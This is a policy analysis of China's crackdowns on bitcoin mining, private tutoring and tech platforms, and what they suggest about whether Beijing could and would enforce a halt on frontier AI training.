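Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the mining ban cost China, but the industry's revenue is a rough upper limit. In 2021 the bitcoin network issued about 900 new coins a day, or 328,500 a year, worth $13 billion at $40,000 each, roughly the mid-2021 price. If Chinese miners earned half of that, their revenue was about $6.6 billion, or 42 billion yuan, a little under 0.04 per cent of China's GDP.

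The actual loss was smaller. Miners spent much of their revenue on electricity, and power companies could sell some of that electricity to other customers. The miners could also sell their machines abroad or move them there. A few technicians can look after thousands of machines, so few people lost their jobs.

The mining ban is limited evidence about AI because it cost China only 0.04 per cent of GDP. Giving up so little does not show that the government would give up anything it values. Mining also revived despite the low national cost, because some places still had power to sell and little to gain from enforcing the ban. A halt can therefore fail even when its national cost is low, if the people who must enforce it bear most of that cost.

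### Growth and youth unemployment

China's economy grew by 8.1 per cent in 2021, according to the International Monetary Fund's *People's Republic of China 2022 Article IV Consultation* (2023). By February 2023 the IMF (2023) put growth in 2022 at 3 per cent and projected 5.2 per cent for 2023. Comparing 2022 with 2021 exaggerates the slowdown, because the economy was rebounding in 2021 from growth of only 2.2 per cent in 2020. The average for 2020 and 2021, a little over 5 per cent, is a fairer baseline and puts the slowdown in 2022 at about 2 percentage points.

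The IMF attributed most of China's economic slowdown to causes other than the crackdowns. Its review of 2022 names the pandemic, the property slump and weaker global growth as the main short-term drags. Real estate investment had contracted by about a fifth in the first eleven months of that year. The previous review, the IMF's *People’s Republic of China 2021 Article IV Consultation* (2022), mentions the technology measures only as a source of "policy uncertainty" and attributes the slowdown that had already begun in 2021 to the withdrawal of government support, Covid outbreaks and property.

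The tutoring ban could not have slowed growth much directly. Families spent 364 billion yuan on academic lessons, about 0.3 per cent of GDP, so growth would have lost no more than 0.3 percentage points in one year even if every lesson had stopped, and many continued. The effect of the platform campaign is harder to bound because it came partly through confidence, which the lockdowns and the property slump were damaging at the same time.

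The crackdowns could plausibly have had a larger effect on youth unemployment, because tutoring and internet companies hired many graduates. The official urban rate for people aged 16 to 24 was 15.4 per cent in mid-2021, according to CNBC Africa's *Why Youth Unemployment Is Surging In China*. It rose to nearly 20 per cent in July 2022 and peaked at 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing it. A new series that excludes students began at 14.9 per cent that December, according to the Rogue Valley Times' *China’s rising youth unemployment signals the nation’s economic woes* (2024). Because the two series measure different things, the lower figure doesn't show that the labour market improved.

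Caixin's *Why Is China's Youth Unemployment So High?* (2022) attributes the rise to the lockdowns and the clampdowns on technology, property and tutoring, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Graduate numbers were rising too, and the education ministry expected 10.76 million in 2022, 1.67 million more than the year before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that the recovery in services could cut the youth unemployment rate by 3 percentage points in one quarter, while the summer's graduates could add 3 to 4. Each of these effects is at least half the size of the two-year rise of about 6 points. These short-term forecasts cannot be added up to explain that rise, but they show that lockdowns and graduation could cause swings this large without any crackdown.

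The 3 million tutoring openings lost to the ban equal more than a quarter of one year's graduates. Even if young people would have filled only some of them, the ban must have made a bad job market noticeably worse.

### The claimed benefits

Of the benefits officials expected, electricity savings are the best documented, although the estimate is uncertain and American mines offset part of the saving. Whether families spent less on tutoring is disputed. The Peking University survey implies that their spending fell from 364 billion yuan to about 250 billion by the second year after the ban, but the mothers Liu and colleagues surveyed spent more where enforcement was stricter. If the Peking University survey is right, families saved roughly 114 billion yuan a year, and tutors and their employers lost the same amount.

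The case against Alibaba should have helped merchants, who could now sell on several platforms and bargain for lower fees. Khoo and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They compared Alibaba with a weighted mixture of similar firms, which stood in for the company as it would have been without the investigation, and found that the case had cut Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7 to 9 per cent. Some of that money may have gone to merchants through lower fees or better terms, but some may have gone to shoppers or been lost in a price war.

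Share prices don't clearly show that rivals benefited. Zhao, in *Regulating big tech in China*, reports that rivals' shares gained when the investigation opened, and interprets this as a sign of healthier competition. Khoo and colleagues found mixed reactions at first, and over the whole investigation JD.com's shares fell 17 to 20 per cent further than expected. Investors may have concluded that regulators would target the rivals next.

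Officials said they restructured Ant to lower financial risk, which is the hardest benefit to check. Ant's new capital requirements and the separation of payments from lending should make a lending crisis less likely, but if no crisis happens, it will be hard to tell whether these changes prevented one.

### Which industries were cheap to close

| | Bitcoin mining | School tutoring | Platform companies |
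|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Few, with no published estimate | Up to 3 million openings lost in four months, from an industry of 10 million workers | Tens of thousands of net cuts in 2022 |
| Public revenue | Little, with no published estimate | At least 11 billion yuan of value-added tax lost in 18 months | About 37 billion yuan gained from the four largest fines, lost tax unknown |
| Investors | Could sell or move their machines | $17 billion lost at three companies before the policy was published | $0.5 to 1.1 trillion lost, only partly because of the crackdown |
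| New firms | Banned | Registrations halved | 17 per cent fewer in neighbouring industries, relative to others |
| What Beijing did | Closed the industry | Closed it or made it non-profit | Fined and restructured the companies |

A government loses little by closing an industry that employs few people and pays little tax. Crypto mining met both conditions. Tutoring paid little tax but employed many people, and Beijing closed the companies anyway, which suggests that jobs alone did not protect an industry in 2021. Tutors were spread across thousands of employers, and many of the largest losses fell on shareholders in New York. Beijing kept the tech platforms open, which were worth about a tenth of GDP at their peak, according to Zhao.

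A halt to large AI training runs would have little effect on jobs and tax revenue, because only a few organisations would stop some work and existing chatbots could keep earning money. Investors could lose much more, because Alibaba and Tencent develop AI as well as running platforms.

The harm a crackdown does also depends on when it happens. Beijing closed the tutoring companies in a year when the economy grew 8.1 per cent. Two years later, when more than a fifth of the young urban labour force was unemployed, the same decision would have put the tutors into a much worse job market.

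## Why Beijing eased, and what it kept

By June 2023, when youth unemployment peaked, Beijing had been easing its campaign against the platform companies for more than a year. It did not ease its crackdowns on crypto mining or private tutoring, although closing the tutoring companies had probably eliminated far more jobs than the platform campaign had.

### Sixteen months of easing

The first clear signal of easing came on 16 March 2022 from the State Council's financial stability committee, which had called for action against bitcoin mining in May 2021. The committee, again under Liu He, told regulators to finish the "rectification" of large platform companies "as soon as possible". Rectification is the official word for making a company correct its conduct under supervision. According to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022), the committee also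 wanted officials to be careful with policies that slow the economy, and to consult the financial regulators before doing anything that would move the capital market.

The committee met during a market panic. The Shanghai Composite index had fallen more than 12 per cent between 1 and 15 March, and an index of mainland companies listed in Hong Kong had fallen 24 per cent, according to Asia Society's *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground*. Atlantic Council's *Beijing’s message to financial markets* treats the statement as a reaction to the sell-off, which also reflected the Omicron outbreak, defaults by property developers and the threat that Chinese companies would lose their American listings. The Shanghai index rose 3.48 per cent on the day of the meeting, recovering about a quarter of its loss.

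On 29 April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, gave the same message at a meeting chaired by Xi. In CSIS's translation, *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022), the leaders warn that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine have made it harder to keep growth, employment and prices stable. They promise to complete the rectification, move to regular supervision and introduce specific measures to support the platforms. Lincoln Daily News' *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy* notes that they gave no timeline. Regulators had already ended a nine-month freeze on new video game licences that month, partly to relieve the economy, according to Asia Financial. At a meeting in May, Liu backed stock-market listings by technology companies at home and abroad, according to DigiChina's translation, *Liu He* (2022).

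Observers disagreed about how much this meant. The Asia Society expected a quick end to the "anti-monopoly" policies, while Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, expected the regulations to stay and officials to carry them out better. Sinocism's forecast was more accurate. On 7 May regulators banned minors from sending virtual gifts to livestreamers, which MERICS's *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral* took as a sign that the old laissez-faire would not return. The CAC fined Didi in July, almost three months after the Politburo had promised to wrap up the crackdown.

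The leadership's language about private capital also changed. At the annual Central Economic Work Conference, which sets policy for the coming year, leaders pledged in 2020 to prevent the "disorderly expansion" of capital. In 2021 they wanted red and green lights for capital, to prevent "barbaric growth", as China Daily (2022) recounts. In December 2022 they dropped the subject and instead promised to support platform companies in "leading development, job creation and international competition", as translated in Pekingnology's *Full text & analysis* (2022). They also wanted officials to check that policies in other fields were consistent with economic policy.

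On 7 January 2023 Guo Shuqing said that the campaign covering the financial businesses of 14 internet companies was "basically complete", according to Central Banking's *Crackdown on internet firms is ‘basically done’*. His statement was narrower than many headlines suggested, since he was not speaking for the antitrust or data regulators. On 7 July the central bank fined Ant, fined Tencent 2.99 billion yuan, and announced that the companies had fixed most of the main problems in their financial businesses, as Chen and Liu report.

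The platform campaign lasted 18 months if it ended with the Politburo's promise, 26 months if with Guo's statement, and 32 months if with the fines.

### What the companies got back

Regulators licensed games again, let Didi take on new users and spoke in favour of foreign listings, but they did not repeal the rules that the campaign had produced. Alibaba still may not require merchants to sell only on its marketplaces. Since February 2022, a company holding data on more than a million users has had to go through a cybersecurity review before it lists abroad.

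Ant has still not listed. A spokesperson told Laura He of CNN in January 2023 that the company had no plan to (*China’s crackdown on tech giants is ‘basically’ over, top official says*). Caijing's *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕* (2026) reports that Ant gave its international, database and digital-technology businesses separate boards in 2024, and that all three sought outside money in the summer of 2026, along with a fourth subsidiary, Lingbo. Ant International raised about $1.2 billion in July, with Ant and Alibaba among the investors, according to Xinhua's *Ant International raises 1.2 bln USD for global expansion* (2026). Chinese media expected Ant International to list in Hong Kong as early as the end of the year, but a person close to Ant told Caijing in August that such talk was premature and that none of the three businesses had begun to prepare a listing.

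The leadership kept courting private business after 2023. On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma and the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek. A law on promoting the private economy took effect that May. It promises private companies equal treatment and restrains officials from imposing arbitrary fines, but it puts the Party in charge of promoting the sector. The law probably would not have stopped the tutoring ban, which the Party centre and the State Council issued together and which applied to a whole industry.

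Regulators also kept acting against the platforms. An amended law on unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids platforms from making merchants sell below cost. In January 2026 the market regulator opened a monopoly case against Trip.com, China's largest online travel agency. This looks like the regular supervision the Politburo had promised, in which agencies act against particular practices one at a time and shareholders don't fear for the whole industry.

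Beijing gave tutoring companies some encouragement but kept its ban on for-profit teaching of school subjects in the compulsory years. In February 2024 the education ministry published draft regulations that would require tutoring businesses to have permits. That August the State Council included education and training in its guidelines for increasing spending on services, and investors bought tutoring shares. But the guidelines let schools buy after-school services in non-academic subjects, which had been legal all along.

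Policy on cryptocurrency became stricter, if anything. Late in 2025 the central bank (PBOC) met with the Supreme People's Court, prosecutors, the NDRC and other agencies to discuss speculation in virtual currencies, according to its *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*. On 6 February 2026 the PBOC and seven other bodies replaced their 2021 notice on trading with a new one. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the new notice keeps the ban on mining and requires existing mining projects to end.

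They also enforced the new notice. In autumn 2026 Solana, a cryptocurrency network, advertised on the Citigroup tower in Shanghai's financial district and planned events in several cities. Officials stopped the events just before they opened, as 每经网's *虚拟货币主要发行平台Solana高调“入沪”被紧急叫停 人民银行有关司局回应* (2026) reports. A central bank official said that even promoting Solana broke the notice, and that the next targets would be crypto dealers in China and the domestic affiliates of foreign platforms.

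### Growth, a finished campaign or rivalry

Officials gave growth and jobs as their reasons for supporting the platforms. Guo told Xinhua that he wanted the companies to lead growth, create jobs and compete abroad. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Liu's committee spoke the day after a two-week collapse in share prices. Bloomberg (2022) also interpreted the December conference as a sign that Beijing wanted the internet sector to help the recovery.

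The growth explanation works better as one about markets than as one about jobs. If jobs had driven the decision to ease, tutoring should have been the first industry to get relief. But in March 2022 Beijing needed investor confidence, and reassuring the shareholders of Alibaba and Tencent would do far more for the stock market than reassuring those of New Oriental.

A second possibility is that the campaign ended because it had achieved its aims. The central bank's statement of July 2023 supports this, and so does the result at Ant, which had restructured its business and accepted a state-owned shareholder with 10 per cent of its consumer-finance unit. The China Project describes this as a stake in Ant itself, but the capital increase was for the unit. But the leadership announced an end before the work was done. In April 2022 the CAC was still investigating Didi, and Ant had more than a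 year of rectification ahead of it. It is also doubtful that the campaign increased competition. Angela Zhang, a law professor who has written a detailed account of the crackdown, argues in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that it attracted no new competitors and seems to have entrenched the existing ones.

The third explanation is that rivalry with the United States made the companies useful again. Liu's committee mentioned their international competitiveness, and the December 2022 conference listed AI and quantum computing among the technologies to speed up. Xi's guests in February 2025 came largely from advanced technology. Yet the rivalry was already intense in 2020, when Washington was cutting Huawei off from foreign chips and Beijing was about to suspend Ant's listing, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the leadership changed course in 2022. One of the first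 concessions also went to video games, which Chan thinks officials saw as having no place in China's high-technology future.

The sell-off probably determined when Beijing began easing, and the unfinished cases determined when the crackdown formally ended. Rivalry seems to have had less effect on this timing than on which companies the leadership favoured afterwards. Ant has adopted an "AI First" strategy, and investors told Caijing that hardware and AI now dominate the market, perhaps leaving little room for financial technology.

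Minutes of the leadership's meetings in early 2022 would explain much of why Beijing eased, but the Party does not publish them. Researchers could instead check whether each company got relief after its share price fell, after its case ended or after it worked on strategic technology, but nobody seems to have done this.

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If weak growth forced the retreat, the leadership should tighten again when the economy recovers, which would fit the cycle the Carnegie Endowment describes. If the campaign had simply run its course, the next one could come whenever the leaders find a new target, regardless of the economy. If rivalry protects companies, makers of chips and AI models should be safe whether the economy is strong or weak, while travel and food-delivery apps should not be.

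The case against Trip.com fits the last of these expectations only loosely. The rule against forced selling below cost is even harder to interpret. Price wars between platforms push down prices in an economy already short of demand, so a government that cared only about growth might have adopted the same rule. A better test would be how Beijing responds to a serious offence by a leading AI developer in a year of strong growth.

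### Zhang's account of the swings

Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, offers a theory that covers the whole movement from laxity to harshness and back. The book compares Chinese regulation to acrobats who form a human pyramid on a tightrope, with party leaders at the top, then regulators, then companies, and at the bottom the consumers and small businesses that use the platforms. Yan (2025), in a review also titled *High Wire*, summarises the model's three features as hierarchy in the institutions, volatility in the process and fragility in the results.

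The volatility starts with officials being accountable to their superiors and not to the public, as Zhang explains in an interview with The Wire China. They therefore take care never to contradict the leaders' priorities. From 2015 the leadership promoted the internet industry, and regulators were lenient with Alibaba even though competitors such as JD.com complained. Abuses accumulated, and the leaders were slow to learn of them.

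When the leaders signalled a change in late 2020, the same habit produced the opposite behaviour. Each agency had to show loyalty and saw a chance to extend its authority before another did. Courts did little to check them. The companies didn't resist either, and Zhang thinks their unusual willingness to cooperate led regulators to overreach further. Investors then became alarmed, the leaders retreated and regulators became timid, which allowed new abuses to build up.

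Zhang cites the draft video game rules of December 2023 as evidence that regulators have become timid. By Zhang's account, lawyers had already seen earlier drafts and the regulator mainly wanted an accomplishment for its end-of-year report, but the market reacted so badly that any agency would now hesitate to issue new rules.

Zhang rejects the view that the crackdown was an assault on private business as such. Two privately controlled financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had ended in scandal, and the central bank feared having to rescue Ant in the same way. It had been tightening the rules for financial technology since 2018 and issued more draft rules in the summer of 2020, before Jack Ma's speech. If this is right, the speech may have affected when and how the authorities acted, but they would have acted on Ant's lending anyway.

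The theory describes the platforms well but is vague about timing, because almost any history fits a model in which officials do too little until they do too much. Yan adds that Zhang is cautious in discussing Xi, who prefers to decide matters with a small group of advisers. If Xi's own priorities matter that much, the agencies' incentives explain how far a campaign overshoots better than when it begins or stops.

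Tutoring fits the model less well. According to Yan, Zhang applies it to that crackdown too, but more than five years later the easing phase has not come. In mining, Beijing kept the ban, while local officials in Xinjiang apparently relaxed enforcement until the inspections of December 2025. Beijing probably kept both crackdowns in place because leaders retreat only when the damage reaches something they care about. Falling share prices did so in March 2022, but neither the miners nor the owners of tutoring companies could put comparable pressure on Beijing.

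In 2024 Zhang placed AI at the very beginning of the cycle. She predicted that regulators would do too little and were highly unlikely to take aggressive action against the large AI companies. A halt would require the leadership to signal a change of course. Her account suggests that the agencies would then move fast and go too far, and that pressure to relent would soon follow.

### How long each measure held

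Persistence is how long the state keeps an order in force and enforces it after the drawbacks appear. An order can remain in force after enforcement stops, as the mining ban did in parts of Xinjiang.

| Measure | Began | Duration by December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new game licences | July 2021 | 9 months | Ended April 2022 |
| Block on Didi's new users | July 2021 | 18 months | Ended January 2023 |
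| Ban on Alibaba's exclusivity terms | April 2021 | Over 5 years, still in force | Three years of compliance reports, ended 2024 |
| Ban on for-profit school tutoring | July 2021 | Over 5 years, still in force | Strict for companies, weak for home tutors |
| Ban on bitcoin mining | May 2021 | Over 5 years, still in force | Came in waves, with local lapses |

Ant's suspended listing is hard to place in the table. The exchange stopped it in November 2020, but by January 2023 Ant had no plan to list, so outsiders cannot tell whether regulators or its own choice has kept it off the market since.

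The bans have lasted much longer than the suspensions, and the figures for the bans are only minimums. The difference is partly by design, since a suspension is supposed to end when the company satisfies the regulator. It also arises because a ban continues unless someone persuades the leadership to repeal it, whereas under a suspension regulators have to keep refusing a company that keeps asking for its permission back.

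The tutoring ban is the best evidence that Beijing can maintain a policy despite economic harm. The leadership kept it through the highest youth unemployment on record, when relaxing it would have given many graduates work. But families could still hire home tutors, and companies such as New Oriental found other things to sell, so the pressure for repeal was weaker than one would expect from the job losses. The mining ban is less useful as evidence of the leadership's resolve because it cost the country little.

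An order to halt frontier AI could take either form. A pause until developers had shown their models to be safe would be a suspension, and it would idle part of the business of Alibaba and Tencent, two of the companies whose shares fell before Beijing retreated in March 2022. A permanent limit on the size of training runs would be closer to the ban on exclusivity, which Alibaba has operated under for more than five years. Such a limit might be easier to keep in force than a pause, as long as it left the companies enough other ways to make money.

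## The powers Beijing already holds over AI developers

Beijing already has several ways to make AI developers obey a pause or a permanent limit, though officials created nearly all of them for other purposes, such as censoring chatbots, keeping technology in China and finding customers for Chinese chip makers.

| Control | Status | What it can stop | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and testing of public AI services | In force since August 2023 | Release to the public in China | Only through rules on training data |
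| Security review of foreign investment | In force since 2021 | Sale of a company to a foreign buyer | None |
| Approval before taking American capital | Reported in April 2026 without official confirmation | Some funding | Indirect |
| Technology export controls | Registration since October 2026, licensing proposed | Transfer of models or ownership abroad | Could hinder a move abroad |
| Guidance on chip purchases | Informal | Purchases of Nvidia chips | Can slow a run or limit its size |
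| Energy reviews, permits and grid power | In force | New data centres, and probably existing ones | Could stop a run at a known site |
| Travel bans | Reported for the founders of one company | Departure of key people | Could hinder a move abroad |

### Filing before release

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could sway opinion or mobilise people. An app that calls a model with an existing filing needs only a registration with the local internet office. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added 133 of those services in September and October. Every app must display the name and filing number of the model behind it, so officials can see which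 products would fail if they withdrew a filing.

The developer has to test its service first. The technical standard that accompanies the rules lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as inciting subversion, discrimination and leaking personal information. The developer must also filter its training data. This filtering rule is the only part of the system that affects how a model is developed before release, and it doesn't limit the model's size or ability.

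A developer that trains a model only for its own researchers does not have to file anything. The CAC could make training less worthwhile by keeping new models off the market, but the rules cover only services to the public in China, so a developer could still sell access abroad. A company with other income, such as Alibaba, could probably bear the loss for years.

### Money and technology crossing the border

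An office within the NDRC has run China's formal security review of foreign investment since 2021. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan to require leading technology companies, including AI start-ups, to get approval before accepting American capital. No official confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. The United States had already restricted such investments in January 2025. The securities regulator is also steering companies away from listing through offshore holding companies, the law firm Withers reports, which makes it harder for foreign backers to sell their stakes.

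These measures would hurt a start-up more than a large company. A developer that cannot raise foreign money may turn to domestic investors, including state funds, which would give officials another way to influence it.

Controls on technology have moved faster. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned or restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The proposed additions cover large models, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

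The proposed export ban would cover technology for generating malicious code, according to Xinhua. It would also cover models trained on the state's most sensitive data and powerful agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, according to *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Other technologies, such as AI that helps find software flaws, would need an export licence.

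Public comment on the proposals closed on 15 November, but one requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The requirement covers licensing a model for use abroad and any change that puts a technology's owner or controller outside China. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

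The proposal is much milder than the July discussions suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The ministries also promise automatic licences for open-source releases, joint research abroad and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas.

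That last concession could weaken a halt. If Beijing banned large training runs at home, the obvious way around the ban would be for a developer to train at its own site in another country, and the proposed rules would license the necessary transfer of technology almost on request. Officials could withdraw the concession, and the register would give them some idea of who was using it. But the proposed rules are meant to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, so they are more permissive toward a Chinese company training in Malaysia than toward a foreign company buying the result.

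### Chips, sites and electricity

Officials have more direct influence over training through the supply of chips. Without publishing a regulation, they told large companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. The more developers depend on Huawei instead, the more easily Beijing can decide who gets new chips. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, with Huawei chips, according to The Next Web. Rationing new chips would prevent a developer from expanding, but the developer could still train on the chips it already has.

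Planners also decide whether a new data centre gets built. The energy reviews that officials in Xinjiang used against working bitcoin mines apply to investment projects in general, so they should also let officials close an AI site without a new law. No such closure has been reported. Cutting off the power would be quicker but would also stop everything else in the building.

Beijing could therefore stop training at a known site within days if it were willing to shut the site. It has no routine procedure for stopping one training run while letting the site's other work continue.

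### Could AI companies leave, as miners did?

The best test of these powers so far is Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Manus went on sale in March 2025 and raised $75 million in May in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, dismissed staff there and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated. The move let it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Beijing did not publicly object. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, which paid about $2 billion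 for it.

On 27 April 2026 the NDRC's security review office banned Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. A legal analysis published by Chambers points out that the deal was formally between an American buyer and a Singaporean seller. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the whole decision in one sentence, without reasons, and ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* notes that the order did not name Meta. Kenneth Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 measures.

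Meta complied, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus deleted some users' data from the months when Meta owned it. *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (Caixin, 2026) reports that Manus's earlier shareholders, among them Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, bought the shares back for $2 billion, and that Manus became independent again on 1 September with its three founders in charge.

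Beijing had power over the founders themselves. In August the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, citing the Financial Times, reported in *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* that China planned to lift a travel ban on them, and that the chief executive, Xiao Hong, had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had assured Manus that its business would not suffer once the separation from Meta was complete. No published rule seems to impose such bans on AI staff in general, so officials can evidently impose them without one.

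Beijing reversed the sale but apparently left the move to Singapore alone. The reversal was also slow and perhaps incomplete. The order came 119 days after the deal, and Manus needed another 127 days to regain its independence. Meta's engineers still know whatever they learned from Manus in the meantime. *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* (晓静, 2026), a report for Tencent's news service, notes that Manus did not disclose its new ownership or how it had divided intellectual property with Meta.

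Beijing had no reason to keep the miners, which weakens the comparison with AI developers. The miners' departure saved electricity, as officials wanted, and customs let the machines out. A departing AI developer would take skills that the leadership considers strategic, and if it kept training abroad, it would defeat the purpose of a halt. Officials would therefore have far more reason to stop it. Since October 2026, a company that moves a listed technology into foreign ownership, as Manus presumably did in 2025, has had to register first.

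Manus is an imperfect stand-in for a frontier developer, though. It built its agent on other companies' models, so it could leave without a large cluster. Alibaba could not move its Chinese customers and data centres to Singapore. The small teams with foreign backers that are most able to leave are also the least able to pay for a frontier training run, unless a rich foreign company takes them in. The Manus order blocks that route, at least for founders who want to be able to travel to and from China.

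### Would these powers stretch to catastrophic risk?

Optimists point out that most of the machinery exists. The CAC already makes developers test their models against a list of 31 risks before release. Its staff learned from an earlier register of recommendation algorithms what to ask companies for and what companies could feasibly change, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Adding "helps to make a biological weapon" or "copies itself to other computers" to the list would be a small administrative step and would fit existing policy. The national emergency plan of 2025 put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and a framework from the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards lists both weapons and self-replicating AI as concerns. Policymakers have been preparing for AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is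 preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) applies the argument to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted access to in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The argument is strong in this case, because a regulator that can hold back a chatbot for answering a question about Tiananmen could also hold one back for writing malware.

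A halt has to take effect before the dangerous model exists, so Beijing would need either a permit for each large training run or an informal order like the one it gave on Nvidia chips. The lack of a law would hardly delay it, since regulators stopped Ant Group's listing a day after summoning its executives.

Sceptics doubt China's regulators more than its rules. One objection is that the regulators are not independent, and so give way to companies, local governments and the Party. The history of the 2023 rules on generative AI partly supports this. The CAC's draft required training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. Baidu, which had just launched its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users, and other companies lobbied quietly against the draft, and the final version was softer. By then the NDRC,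 whose main concern is growth, had gained influence as the CAC lost it. The NDRC also promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence.

That might just be sensible consultation about a badly drafted rule. The commerce ministry also asked major companies for their views before publishing the October export proposals, according to its answers to journalists. But companies would use the same channels to argue for exceptions to a halt, and they know far more about training AI models than those officials do.

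China has no independent AI regulator that could enforce a rule when the government finds it inconvenient. If the Party centre ordered a halt and meant it, a regulator that obeyed the Party would be an advantage. Lobbying did not save the tutoring companies. But the lack of independence would become dangerous if the leadership later lost interest or quietly exempted the army, because no regulator could insist on the original order.

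China's civilian nuclear industry suggests a partial remedy. Its regulators are part of the state, but they have their own technical staff, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some sites. Outside inspectors can make it harder to abandon a rule in secret, even though they can't make a Chinese regulator independent.

The other objection is that regulators lack the skill to judge frontier models. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and was not set up to test frontier models. Some of its members did test models, including for whether they could advise users on making dangerous chemicals,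 but the quality of these tests was "sometimes unclear". Two of those members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also build models, so they are not neutral examiners.

This objection is stronger against a pause than against a flat limit on the size of training runs. A pause that ends once developers have shown that their models are safe requires someone to judge the evidence, and nobody does that very well. A limit requires inspectors to count chips and check what they are running, which is hard but calls for less scientific judgement. The workload would also be small compared with the CAC's filings, because so few organisations have a large enough cluster.

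### Has any rule ever delayed a training run?

The rules on public AI services have delayed releases. Baidu showed Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, after the new rules had taken effect. Baidu was free to train a successor while it waited.

The closest Beijing has come to delaying a training run was through its guidance on chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for the training, and the model missed its planned release. If the report is right, officials unintentionally slowed one of China's best developers while trying to promote a domestic supplier. DeepSeek could also drop their suggestion when it did not work,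 but it could hardly have ignored an order to stop.

There is no public record of Chinese regulators telling a company to postpone or abandon a training run because of what the model might be able to do. They could have done so privately, but reporters would probably have heard about an order that idled thousands of chips at a leading laboratory. Reporters did learn of the chip guidance, the July talks on overseas access and the travel ban on Manus's founders, all of which the authorities had kept quiet.

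## Disfavoured industries and strategic ones

Beijing has not used its powers over AI developers to stop a training run, and the simplest explanation is that it doesn't want to. On this view, mining and tutoring were disfavoured industries that the leadership could close without losing much it valued, while AI is a strategic technology. This explanation is circular if "disfavoured" just means that Beijing closed the industry, so the distinction has to rest on what the leaders stood to lose, judged from the situation before they acted.

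### What the leadership would lose

Four losses matter most to leaders who are considering a halt: economic growth, military strength, their position against rival countries, and the careers of officials who have staked their records on the industry. Let *L* stand for the total as the leaders see it, *D* for the damage they fear if the industry carries on, and *p* for how likely they think that damage is. They have reason to order a halt when

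*p* × *D* > *L*

Disfavoured industries have a small *L*, and strategic ones have a large *L*. No leadership works this out with numbers, but the inequality separates two claims that people often confuse. The claim that AI is too valuable to halt is about *L*, while the claim that a disaster would change Beijing's mind is about *p* and *D*.

| Loss from a halt | Bitcoin mining | School tutoring | Consumer platforms | Frontier AI |
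|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Revenue of about 0.04 per cent of GDP | Academic lessons worth about 0.3 per cent of GDP | Large, through jobs and the stock market | Small so far, large in the leaders' plans |
| Military strength | None | None | Little | High |
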